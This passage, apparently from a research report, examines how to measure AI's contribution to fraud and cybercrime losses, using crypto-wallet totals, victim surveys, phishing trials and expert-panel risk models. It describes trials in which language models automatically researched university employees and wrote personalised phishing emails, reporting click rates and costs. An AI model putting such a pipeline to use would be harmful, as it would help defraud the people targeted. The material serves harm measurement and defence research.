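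If AI replaces these workers, gangs should pay less for each captive and hold fewer people. If it makes each worker more productive, gangs may pay more and traffic more people. Fraud can grow in either case. Suppose a compound has 300 workers who each take $350 a day from victims, and AI doubles that amount. If the gang then keeps only 200 workers, it takes a third more than before. Fewer captives would be good news about trafficking but would not show that AI had reduced fraud.

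Police raids and border closures also affect how many people gangs hold and what gangs pay for them. Ransoms are a worse measure than the prices gangs pay each other, because a ransom depends on what the captive's family can afford. Most of the information comes from people who escaped, and it often arrives long after the events. Recruiters' advertisements could provide a quicker signal. If AI now translates the conversations, recruiters should ask less often for workers who speak the victims' language.

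### Money received by criminal wallets

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that the need for trained staff once limited how many victims a gang could work on, and that AI removed this limit. Its figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment between wallets, so investigators who know that a wallet belongs to scammers can add up what it receives. These totals measure real payments instead of asking prices, and they don't depend on victims reporting the crime.

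Chainalysis compared scam operations that had visible payment links to sellers of AI tools with operations that had none. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, the linked operations took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the others' $719,000. The Next Web adds that the linked operations handled 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others, and concludes that they reached more people and persuaded more of them. The figures don't show that they persuaded a larger share of the people they reached, because nobody counted those who refused to pay. If both groups ran for equally long, the linked operations took only about half as much per transfer.

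Using 4.5 as r, the relative effect of AI on an attempt, would be a mistake because large gangs can more easily afford AI tools, and they make more payments, which gives investigators more chances to notice one to an AI seller. Suppose half of all operations take $4 million and half take $400,000, and AI makes no difference to either amount. If investigators find an AI link for 80% of the large operations and 20% of the small ones, the linked group will still average $3.28 million, nearly three times the unlinked group's $1.12 million. A fairer test would compare the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI seller, alongside operations of similar size that never made one.

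Early totals are incomplete because investigators are still identifying scammers' wallets. ForkLog reports that Chainalysis had found $14 billion in scam payments for 2025 and expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it identified more wallets. It had already raised its 2024 figure from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Comparing the first figures for both years gives growth of 41%, while comparing the first 2025 figure with the revised 2024 figure gives 17%. The 41% is the fairer comparison, but only if investigators had found the same share of wallets by the same point in both years. News reports tend to omit this uncertainty. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) reports the projected $17 billion as money already stolen.

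Widening the definition can have an even larger effect. When Chainalysis nearly doubled its estimate of all illicit payments in 2023, much of the increase came from adding sellers of laundering and other services to criminals, including those on the Huione marketplace. Estimates for the same year also differ between companies. The Senate Banking Committee's *national security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* cites estimates for Chinese laundering networks in 2025 of just over $16 billion from Chainalysis and over $100 billion from TRM Labs. The TRM Labs figure exceeds Chainalysis's total for all cryptocurrency laundering that year, about $82 billion according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

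Researchers could reduce the problem by following a fixed set of wallets, but criminals replace their wallets, so the total for any fixed set would fall even if fraud were growing. Researchers could instead count, for each year, only the wallets that investigators had identified within, say, six months of the end of that year. This would still fail if investigators got better at identifying wallets, perhaps with the help of AI.

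### When laundering is the bottleneck

A fraudster must persuade a victim to pay, then turn the payment into money that banks and police can't trace or take back. Suppose a gang can persuade victims to send $1 million a week, but its launderers can move only $600,000 before banks freeze and return the rest. If AI doubles the amount that victims send, the gang still keeps $600,000, and AI adds nothing to the final losses. Cheaper text may not help much even without such a limit. If writing messages makes up 5% of a gang's costs, free text cuts those costs by 5% at most.

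Turning stolen accounts into cash was hard long before chatbots. One study that Herley and Florêncio reviewed found that people who could do it were among the most sought-after specialists in the chat rooms. According to Symantec's figures from the time, they asked for 8% to 50% of the money.

*All the Pieces Matter!* suggests that laundering is still a separate and difficult trade. Of the 19,720 accounts that posted about acquiring stolen card data on the forum Dread, only 1,067 also posted in its laundering community, so most of the others presumably relied on someone else for laundering or gave up. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of the work. AI came up in 1.04% of posts and comments about hacking but only 0.04% of those about laundering. This is consistent with AI having done little to help with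 laundering, the hardest stage, though launderers may prefer not to discuss their methods.

A bottleneck can also widen for reasons unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Government reports that Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in 2025. Suppose the gang's launderers can now move $1.2 million a week. Without AI, the gang would keep all of the $1 million that victims send, and with AI it keeps $1.2 million. AI's contribution has risen from zero to 17%, although the AI tools haven't changed. Most of the growth from $600,000 to $1.2 million would still have happened without AI.

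The launderers' commission could help distinguish these explanations. If AI increases the amount of stolen money faster than launderers can handle it, they should be able to charge more. If their commission falls while the amount they handle rises, laundering has become easier, and fraud may have grown for that reason alone. But AI could also make laundering cheaper by producing fake documents and faces that pass a bank's identity checks, so researchers would also need the price of ready-made bank accounts in false names, which should fall if criminals can use AI to open them.

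## Do victims' losses change in a way that points to AI?

Victims lose what fraudsters take, so AI's effect might also show up in the sizes of victims' losses. AI could increase the number of small losses, large losses, or both.

Small losses should become more common if automation makes small targets worth attacking. A fraudster profits on average only if the chance of success multiplied by the likely takings exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose one target in 50 pays. If an attempt takes $20 of labour, the fraudster breaks even at $1,000 per victim. If AI cuts the cost to $1, he breaks even at $50, and people with only a few hundred dollars to lose become profitable targets.

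Large losses could become more common if AI helps criminals choose rich victims or impersonate people those victims trust. Lukosiute and colleagues mention an attacker who used Anthropic's model Claude to sort stolen data by its intelligence value. That was espionage, but a thief could rank bank customers by their savings in the same way. But AI-based payment checks may stop large transfers more often than small ones, which would make large losses less common.

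The average loss can hide both effects. Suppose that without AI there would be 100 victims, of whom 60 lose $300, 35 lose $2,000 and 5 lose $50,000. AI then adds 50 victims who lose $300 each, or turns three of the $2,000 losses into $50,000 losses, or does both:

| | Victims | Median loss | Mean loss | Losses of $10,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | $300 | $3,380 | 5 | $338,000 |
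| AI adds small losses | 150 | $300 | $2,353 | 5 | $353,000 |
| AI makes three losses larger | 100 | $300 | $4,820 | 8 | $482,000 |
| Both | 150 | $300 | $3,313 | 8 | $497,000 |

In the last row, the number of victims rises by 50% and the total loss by 47%, but the mean falls by 2% and the median stays the same. Higher percentiles can mislead too. In the second row, the five worst-hit people lose as much as before, but the 96th percentile drops from $50,000 to $2,000 because the new small losses push everyone else up the ranking. A safer measure is the number of people per 100,000 who lose less than $500, more than $10,000, and so on, counted separately for each type of fraud.

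### The Gallup survey

Some of the most detailed recent figures on American victims come from *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey Gallup ran with the non-profit Stop Scams Alliance. The funders include banks, telephone companies and Meta. In January and February 2026, Gallup questioned 5,173 adults about the previous year. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, which excludes most identity theft and card fraud.

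About 6% of respondents said that they had been scammed in 2025, and another 4% said that someone else in their household had. Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, adds that 56% of the scams cost $500 or less. The mean was $5,578. Gallup estimates total losses as

5.8% × 267.2 million adults × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion.

The $4,371 is the mean loss for the roughly 300 respondents who were victims themselves. The more prominent figure, $5,578, is the mean for all 472 scams that respondents described, including those that hit other members of their households. The scams against other household members must have cost about $7,700 on average, perhaps because respondents hear about such losses mainly when they are large. Using $5,578 in the formula would give $86 billion.

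Gallup's $68 billion total omits some losses, because the survey asked only about the most expensive scam in each household and left out victims under 18. The total has a 95% interval of $33 billion to $114 billion, though Gallup's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), doesn't give it. If AI had raised losses by 20%, it would account for about $11 billion of the total, far too little to notice within that range. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) puts consumer losses above the range, at $196 billion a year after allowing for under-reporting, according to the Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025).

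The survey is more useful for showing which losses victims don't report to the authorities. Victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or another federal agency, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. If AI led to a million extra scams of $100 each, federal agencies would receive only about 30,000 extra reports, so complaint data would miss nearly all of the small losses that cheap automation might add.

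Gallup also asked, "Did the scam include any of the following?" and listed features such as an advance fee, an investment opportunity, and AI or a deepfake (a faked image, video or voice). Respondents said yes to AI or a deepfake for 12% of the 472 scams. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%.

Gallup's 12% is more than five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. Gallup asked everyone about AI, which probably explains some of the difference. Respondents, like people who complain to the FBI, may have misjudged whether a scammer used AI, and some were describing a scam against somebody else. The 12% is also a share of successful scams, not of attempts. If AI doubled an attempt's chance of success, scammers would need to use it in only about 6% of attempts for it to be involved in 12% of successful scams.

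To see whether AI changes the size of losses, we would want to compare losses in the 12% with losses in the rest. Gallup doesn't publish those figures. Even if it did, the 12% covers fewer than 60 scams, so one or two large losses could determine the result.

### When a few answers decide the total

Each of Gallup's respondents represents about 52,000 American adults. If one more of them had lost $500,000, the mean loss would have risen by about $1,650, or 38%, and the national total by about $26 billion.

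Such losses do happen. Suppose one adult in 50,000 loses $500,000 in a year, for a national total of $2.7 billion. A survey of this size has about a 10% chance of including one of these people. Its estimate will be $2.7 billion too low if it includes none of them and at least $23 billion too high if it includes any. Gallup's interval can't fully allow for this, because Gallup calculated it by repeatedly resampling the answers it already had, and no resample can contain a loss larger than the largest one reported.

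Florêncio and Herley (2016) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that errors of this kind ruin most estimates of cybercrime losses. The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages have to match. Most of the gap comes from a few men who claim 100 partners or more, and it almost disappears among the 90% of people who report fewer than 20. Researchers can't check victims' reported losses against scammers' reported gains, because scammers don't answer surveys.

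Mistakes and lies also tend to push the average up. A careless or angry respondent can add any amount to a $500 loss but can subtract at most $500. People can understate a $50,000 loss too, but far fewer people have one. Invented losses matter more when real victims are rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported losses are false. If 5.8% of people report being victims, as Gallup found, the same 1% would account for about a sixth of them.

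One extreme answer in one year could create a false trend, even though a steady number of liars would not. Florêncio and Herley list three FTC estimates of the cost of identity theft: $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. If ChatGPT had come out in 2007, the rise from 2006 to 2008 might have been mistaken for an enormous AI effect. But the FTC had excluded two of about 5,000 respondents from the 2006 estimate, one of whom had reported a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. Including them would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the 2006 estimate to about $53 billion and making the series look nearly flat.

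As a warning sign, they suggest dividing the mean loss by the median. They give a ratio of 4.12 for American household wealth and say that anything higher calls for samples too large to be feasible. For Gallup's scams the ratio is 11. (The 4.12 looks like a slip. In the curve they use for wealth, it is the mean divided by the smallest value, and the mean is only about 2.4 times the median.)

However, their curve, a Pareto distribution, exaggerates the problem for Gallup's data. With a ratio of 11, it implies that the worst-hit 1% of victims suffer about 80% of the losses. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, fits better. The middle half of Gallup's losses ran from $125 to $2,000, a factor of four on either side of the $500 median, and a log-normal has this symmetry. It also predicts a mean of about $4,100, close to what Gallup found. On this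 curve, the worst-hit 1% still suffer about 40% of the losses, so the total depends heavily on three of Gallup's 300 victims.

Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that the surveys they examined deserve no trust at all is fair for dollar totals but too harsh for simpler quantities, such as the number of victims. Two surveys of about 10,000 people each would usually be enough to detect a 20% rise in the number of victims if the starting rate is the one Gallup found. Judging by the width of Gallup's interval, detecting a 20% rise in the mean loss would take more than 200,000 people in each survey. A survey of feasible size could therefore find the extra victims if AI mostly adds small losses, but extra large losses would be much harder to find.

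### What a better survey can do

Herley later helped run a survey of 11,953 Americans that avoids some of these faults (Breen, Herley and Redmiles 2022, *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*). The $500 billion estimate of global cybercrime takes its figure of $49 per adult from this survey, with the sample size rounded to 10,000. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer this survey to others partly because it describes each crime in plain language, which makes respondents less likely to report the wrong things. It also gives medians and the 10th and 90th percentiles, which show how uneven the losses are.

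| Crime | Adults affected in a year | Mean loss | Approximate victims in sample | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and card fraud | 1.08% | $3,546 | 129 | 78% |
| Goods paid for but never delivered | 3.21% | $117 | 383 | 8% |
| Fee paid for a reward that never comes | 0.28% | $1,659 | 33 | 9% |
| Goods sent but never paid for | 0.34% | $419 | 41 | 3% |
| Extortion | 0.12% | $759 | 14 | 2% |
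| Refund of a fake overpayment | 0.05% | $376 | 6 | under 1% |

As with complaints to the FBI, an effect of AI would show more clearly in the figures for one type of crime than in the total. If AI made fake online shops so easy to build that twice as many people paid for goods that never arrived, the number of cases in the table would rise by 63%, but total losses would rise by only 8%. However, even a survey this large found only about 14 victims of extortion, which is too few for a reliable average.

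Researchers can also check the largest reported losses, as the FTC did in 2006, by asking respondents for details or a bank statement. Or they can use a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the largest losses. It is much more stable than an ordinary mean, but it can discard the change we are looking for. In the example of 100 victims, the mean without the largest 10% of losses is $867 whether or not AI has turned three $2,000 losses into $50,000 ones. A trimmed mean is therefore better for testing the prediction about small losses than the one about large losses.

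To measure large losses, researchers could borrow a method from the Federal Reserve's survey of household wealth. According to Florêncio and Herley, that survey combined a random sample of 3,824 households with 438 from much richer groups, which provided far more information about the wealthiest households. A fraud survey could likewise include extra people whose banks had recorded unusually large transfers, then give their answers less weight because they were more likely to be selected.

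Breen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, before ChatGPT, so a repeat with the same questions would be very informative. Gallup's survey can't take its place because it covers largely different crimes. It left out most of the bank and card fraud that dominates the earlier survey, and included the investment scams that the earlier survey left out. Gallup's $68 billion total comes to about $254 per adult for 2025, roughly four times the 2020 figure after inflation, but the difference in coverage makes that a poor measure of how losses changed.

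Australia does repeat its survey. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) reports that fraud and scams became more common between 2024 and 2025, while average net losses did not change for any type of cybercrime. The previous round, *Cybercrime in Australia 2024* (2025), also found that financial losses had changed little. More victims with the same average loss fits the last row of the example, but equal growth in fraud of every size for some reason unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

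The loss figures are weak evidence. Lukosiute and colleagues note that a mean loss in the 2024 round rests on only 40 respondents, so a finding of no change may only mean that the survey could not detect one. Net losses also leave out money that victims got back. If the average theft rises from $1,000 to $1,200 while the share recovered rises from 40% to 50%, the net loss stays at $600.

### Other reasons for losses to change

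Cryptocurrency is probably the most serious rival explanation for growth in large losses. A victim can send a whole life's savings in one transfer, and no bank can reverse it. The online appendices to *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) break down payments to fraudsters by method. Cryptocurrency's share rose from 1.2% in 2018 to 33.5% in the first half of 2022, while the share of bank transfers rose from 15.6% to 32.3%. Both increases came before ChatGPT's release, so a further rise in large losses since then could be the same trend continuing.

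Faster payments could produce the other predicted change without AI. Among the scam victims in Gallup's survey who sent the money themselves, 42% used a payment app. When people can send $60 to a stranger in seconds, small scams become more profitable even if the scammer writes every message by hand. Instant payments also give banks less time to stop large transfers, so they may add both small and large losses.

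A rule that makes banks refund victims lowers net losses at once, but not the amount originally lost, which is what Gallup asked about. It also gives banks a reason to block more payments and may make some customers less careful. Because it encourages people to report small losses they would once have ignored, a bank's records could show a surge of small frauds when only the reporting had changed.

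The population ages too slowly to explain sudden jumps in losses, although ageing should add large losses because older people tend to have more savings. Figures from the Consumer Federation of America show that losses reported to the FBI in 2025 rose by 61% among people over 60, to $7.7 billion, and by 4% among people in their twenties. The number of Americans over 60 grows by only a few per cent a year, so most of the 61% must have another cause. Ash reports that people of all ages were about equally likely to be scammed, which suggests that the amount each victim loses matters more than the number of older victims. Older victims may also have become more willing to complain.

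Bank records could separate many of these causes. Banks record the date, amount and payment method, the customer's age and any refund. Victims also report scams to banks far more often than to the government. In Gallup's survey, 55% told a bank and 13% told the FTC or federal law enforcement. If losses under $500 became much more common among bank transfers by customers in their thirties, neither cryptocurrency nor ageing could explain the change. Refund rules and instant payments usually start on a known date, so researchers could check whether the change began then, or whether it also appeared at banks that had not yet adopted them.

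Even then, AI would be only one of the remaining explanations. To test AI's role more directly, researchers would need a control series, such as thefts with copied cards. They would also want several years of records from before 2022 and a survey to catch the small losses that customers never report and the cryptocurrency payments that banks cannot see.

None of the surveys described above comes close to this. Gallup's covers a single year, Breen and colleagues conducted theirs before chatbots were in wide use, and the Australian series measures losses too imprecisely to break them down by age and payment method.

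## Can trials of AI-assisted attacks be scaled up to a population?

Complaints, prices and surveys record harm that has already happened, and researchers then have to work out how much of it AI added. They can also start from a single attack and work upwards. In a trial they measure r, the harm an AI-assisted attempt does relative to an unassisted one. They take the involvement share, p, from field data such as the study of Barracuda's email. If the number of attempts and the defences stay the same, the formula for C reduces to

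C = 1 − 1/(1 + p(r − 1)).

Phishing is the easiest attack to test in this way, because many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails as training.

### The trial with 7,700 participants

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university. For 3,310 of them, the process was fully automated. Software searched the web for the person's email address and kept the first five results. Small open-weight language models then wrote a short profile of the person, picked a plausible sender and composed a message, typically an invitation to a conference or a collaboration. Each email cost about $0.03.

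A researcher who specialises in phishing wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic message, either a password reset based on an old training exercise or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Message | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
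| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent there and by emails delivered in the other rows.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, and that generic messages do about equally well whoever writes them. Personalisation clearly increases clicks but probably doesn't triple them, because part of the measured difference comes from who received which message. The 3,731 employees with no public information online all got generic messages, since there was nothing to personalise them with. They clicked on only 3% to 4% of these messages, perhaps because more of their accounts were unused. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have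 public information, and this group clicked on about 5.8%. AI personalisation raised the click rate to about 1.8 times this group's. Only about 32 people in the group clicked, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 2.5.

The finding on generic messages comes from only one message of each kind, and the two messages covered different topics. Two earlier exercises at the same university used messages written by people and had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the choice of message may affect click rates more than whether AI or a person wrote it.

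A smaller trial had found a much larger effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The click rate for fully automated emails was 4.5 times the rate for the ordinary scam. But only three people in a group of 25 clicked on the ordinary scam, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14. The volunteers had also signed up for a $5 reward and expected "targeted marketing emails", which may be why so many of them clicked.

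AI matched human experts in the 2024 trial, but in the larger, later trial its emails got less than half as many clicks as a researcher's. Heiding and colleagues ran the 2024 trial with stronger models, and their volunteers had disclosed their field and where they worked or studied. Their human experts wrote a single email for the whole group, whereas the researcher in the later trial wrote a new one for each target.

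### From clicks to AI's contribution

Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025. If AI-written messages do the same harm as others, r is 1 and AI contributes nothing. If they do three times as much, r is 3, and out of every 100 messages, 86 do one unit of harm each and 14 do three units each. The total is 128 units instead of 100, so C is 28/128, or about 22%.

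The trials offer several values of r between and beyond these two, depending on what the offender would have sent without AI:

| AI message compared with | r | C if p = 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Generic for generic, large trial | 0.9 | −1% |
| Personalised by AI against generic, all recipients | 2.6 | 18% |
| The same, only recipients with public information | 1.8 | 10% |
| Personalised by AI against personalised by a person | 0.4 | −9% |
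| 2024 trial, against an ordinary scam | 4.5 | 33% |
| 2024 trial, against human experts | 1 | 0 |

For business email compromise, the comparison with hand-written personalised messages may be the most relevant, because these fraudsters were finding out who pays whose invoices before chatbots existed. This comparison gives a negative C because the AI emails were worse than the ones they would replace. But the result assumes that offenders send no more messages than before, which is hard to believe when a message that took a skilled person seven minutes now takes a computer 45 seconds. A 9% increase in attempts would bring C back to zero.

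None of the values in the table is a finding about real fraud, partly because p and r have to describe the same use of AI. The 14% includes any message that a detector classifies as AI-written, even if a person chose the target and the story and the model only wrote the text. Suppose AI personalised a quarter of these messages and tripled their harm, while the rest did as much harm as messages written by a person. The average r would then be 1.5, and C would be 6.5% instead of 22%.

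Clicks are also a poor measure of losses. A lecturer only has to open a conference invitation to count as a click, but a fraudulent payment requires a bookkeeper to accept a supplier's new bank details and the bank to let the money through. Suppose 1,000 generic emails bring 40 clicks and 4 payments, while 1,000 personalised ones bring 120 clicks and 6 payments, because most of the extra people stop when somebody asks for money. Then r is 3 for clicks but only 1.5 for payments. Losses could also rise by more than clicks if personalised emails were better at reaching people who control large sums. Researchers can't let participants lose their savings, but they could follow them a step or two past the click, for example by counting how many enter a password on a fake login page.

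The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on longer sequences of tasks from romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. These tests cover more of the crime than a test of a single email does, but they measure how much a model helps the offender and don't show how victims would respond.

University employees are not typical targets either. Those in this trial had regular security training, and the university had told them a week before the first emails that an exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues therefore regard the click rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the rates, but not necessarily for r, which is a ratio. A warning that halved every click rate would leave r unchanged, and one that made people suspicious mainly of password resets would make r too high. Newer models would probably write better emails than the small ones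 in this trial, which would make r higher for current attacks.

Finally, the researchers chose how many emails to send and set the defences in advance, so the trial can't be used to estimate v or d. They configured the spam filter to let all their messages through. This probably made little difference at first, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages in a separate check, but a filter can learn to block a campaign that reuses the same senders. Employees who have received ten personalised fakes may also be harder to fool than those who have received one.

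### Replacing missing data with expert judgement

To include volume, modellers have turned to experts' estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model,

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

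One model by Murray and colleagues covers ransomware gangs that break into small firms, copy and encrypt their files, and demand payment. Without useful help from AI, the model assumes 10 gangs that each make 200 attempts a year. It breaks an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and taking over an administrator's account, and multiplies the chances of success at each step to get an overall chance of 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, mostly for recovery, so the estimated total loss is about $102 million a year.

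Next, they need to know how these numbers change as AI improves. They measure AI's ability by the hardest task it can solve on one of two benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. No data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so experts have to estimate the link. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, points out that the nuclear industry relies on expert judgement for similar reasons.

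Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked as a Delphi panel, in which people make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. Each scenario required about 50 such estimates per expert, so the human panel covered only the scenario on small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. A computer then drew values at random from the ranges and multiplied them, repeating this many times to get a distribution of yearly harm.

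The AI-run panel also estimated values for the small-firm scenario, shown below. The AI columns give the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| | Without useful AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

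If we take $102 million as the harm without AI, the top of the range in the middle column means that AI accounts for 94% of the harm, and the bottom means that it prevented 91% of the harm there would have been. Much of this width comes from not knowing the number of gangs or their success rate even without AI. Asking experts directly for the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it would avoid some of this uncertainty. The most likely value is also a poor guide to the average, which a few very high estimates can pull up. Murray and colleagues compare averages when they report whether AI adds to the harm.

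By that measure, AI as of October 2025 increased the harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had left out kinds of attack in which they expected AI to make little difference. The two decreases, in espionage and in ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. One argument from the AI-run panel was that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the panel's ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Narrowing a range by cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

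In the one scenario that both panels estimated, the AI-run panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and in some cases the human panel's estimate of the total increase was more than ten times as large. Results for the other eight scenarios might have been very different if people had made the estimates. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but they were all the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates were accurate.

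*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports more encouraging results for AI-run panels. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with actual benchmark results, and in one comparison an AI-run panel came closer to a human panel than two human panels came to each other. But predicting how a model will do on a test is a different problem from predicting how many criminals will use it. Two human panels can also differ widely, and in that case a smaller gap between an AI-run panel and a human one shows little.

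The choice of benchmarks is another weakness. Neither tests whether a model can deceive people, even though phishing is the scenario with the largest increase. For small-firm ransomware, the estimated chance that a victim pays depends on how well the AI solves puzzles that include code-breaking, because the modellers had no better measure. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the work, one of the modellers says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the work's main limitation, and doubts that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview.

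In the notation used here, these models estimate v and r but set p and d to 1, which assumes that every attacker uses the best AI, no safeguard stops them, and defenders do nothing new. Murray and colleagues justify the last assumption by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The models therefore estimate a gross effect under full adoption, which could be far above AI's present contribution even if every estimate were right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and offer them mainly so that other experts can see where they disagree. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes models of linked probabilities, with phishing as its case study.

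### Asking a panel for the answer

Experts can also estimate the total effect without modeling each step. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group's median estimates of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that AI capable of helping to build such worms was widely available. That would put C for worms between 50% and 80%, but only in that hypothetical world.

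*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used the same approach for epidemics. The median forecast from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. This implies a C of 80% for the expected number of such epidemics. Nobody will be able to check this estimate against actual epidemics, because even the higher risk amounts to about one every 67 years.

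Fraud and hacking happen often enough for a panel to learn from its mistakes. Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists. It would list representative attacks, weight each by its share of total damage, and follow a few signals for each, such as AI-generated code in malware. From time to time it would judge how much AI had added to the damage. If it judged that AI had raised damage by 10% in crimes that make up 60% of the total, by 100% in crimes that make up 10%, and not at all in the rest, the overall increase would be 16%.

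Such a panel could combine evidence that no formula can handle, and the weights would stop a spectacular but rare attack from dominating its judgement. But most of the signals show only that criminals use AI, so the panel would still have to guess what they would have done without it. Its members would also read the same news and might share the same mistakes. Malcolm Murray's essay on the missing jump in cybercrime is a reason for caution because the experts he surveyed in 2024 expected large increases that he could not find a year later.

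The panel could guard against this by making predictions that others can score. For instance, each member could predict the click rates before the next phishing trial and the number of business email compromise complaints before each FBI report. Members who predicted badly would get less weight, though good scores would not prove that a member was right about the counterfactual, which nobody observes.

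### The comparison with climate attribution

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because they cannot observe an Earth without human greenhouse gas emissions. To estimate how much climate change contributed to a heatwave, they run a climate model many times with today's atmosphere and many times with the atmosphere as it would be without those emissions. If a heatwave that severe occurs in 400 of 10,000 simulated summers with the emissions and 100 of 10,000 without them, three quarters of the risk is due to the emissions. This is the same calculation as C, with simulated frequencies in place of crime totals.

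We can trust the simulated world without emissions, within limits, because the models rest on physical laws that hold with or without emissions and have passed many tests. Given the actual history of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and sunlight, they roughly reproduce the warming since the nineteenth century, but they don't if the greenhouse gases are left out. They also predict that greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, modellers forecast a temporary cooling of about half a degree, and roughly that much followed. For heatwaves, researchers can compare the models with decades of local temperature records and drop those that match poorly. Results are less reliable for small, violent events such as hailstorms, which the models reproduce poorly.

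Crime models have passed few tests of this kind, but Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware baseline against outside data. In that baseline, 10 gangs of 10 people each collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people in this business all earned at that rate, the total would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis counted for 2024. The comparison supports the assumed earnings per person, but it doesn't test how gangs respond to a better AI model, which determines C.

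The baseline also changes for reasons the models leave out. In one industry survey used in the models, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell by 46% between 2024 and 2025. At that lower cost, AI could have raised the number of successful attacks by 85% over that year without raising total recovery costs. Climate models can include volcanic eruptions because physicists know how ash and gas affect sunlight, but no comparable law describes how gangs, insurers and police respond to one another. Criminals and banks can also change their behaviour after reading a forecast.

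Modellers could test a crime model against a sudden change of known size, such as the arrest of a gang that carried out a tenth of all ransomware attacks. Before the figures come in, they could publish the drop they expect and how soon they expect other gangs to make up for it. They could publish a similar forecast when a company releases a much more capable open-weight model. A few correct forecasts would be better evidence for the crime model than agreement among the experts who supplied its numbers.
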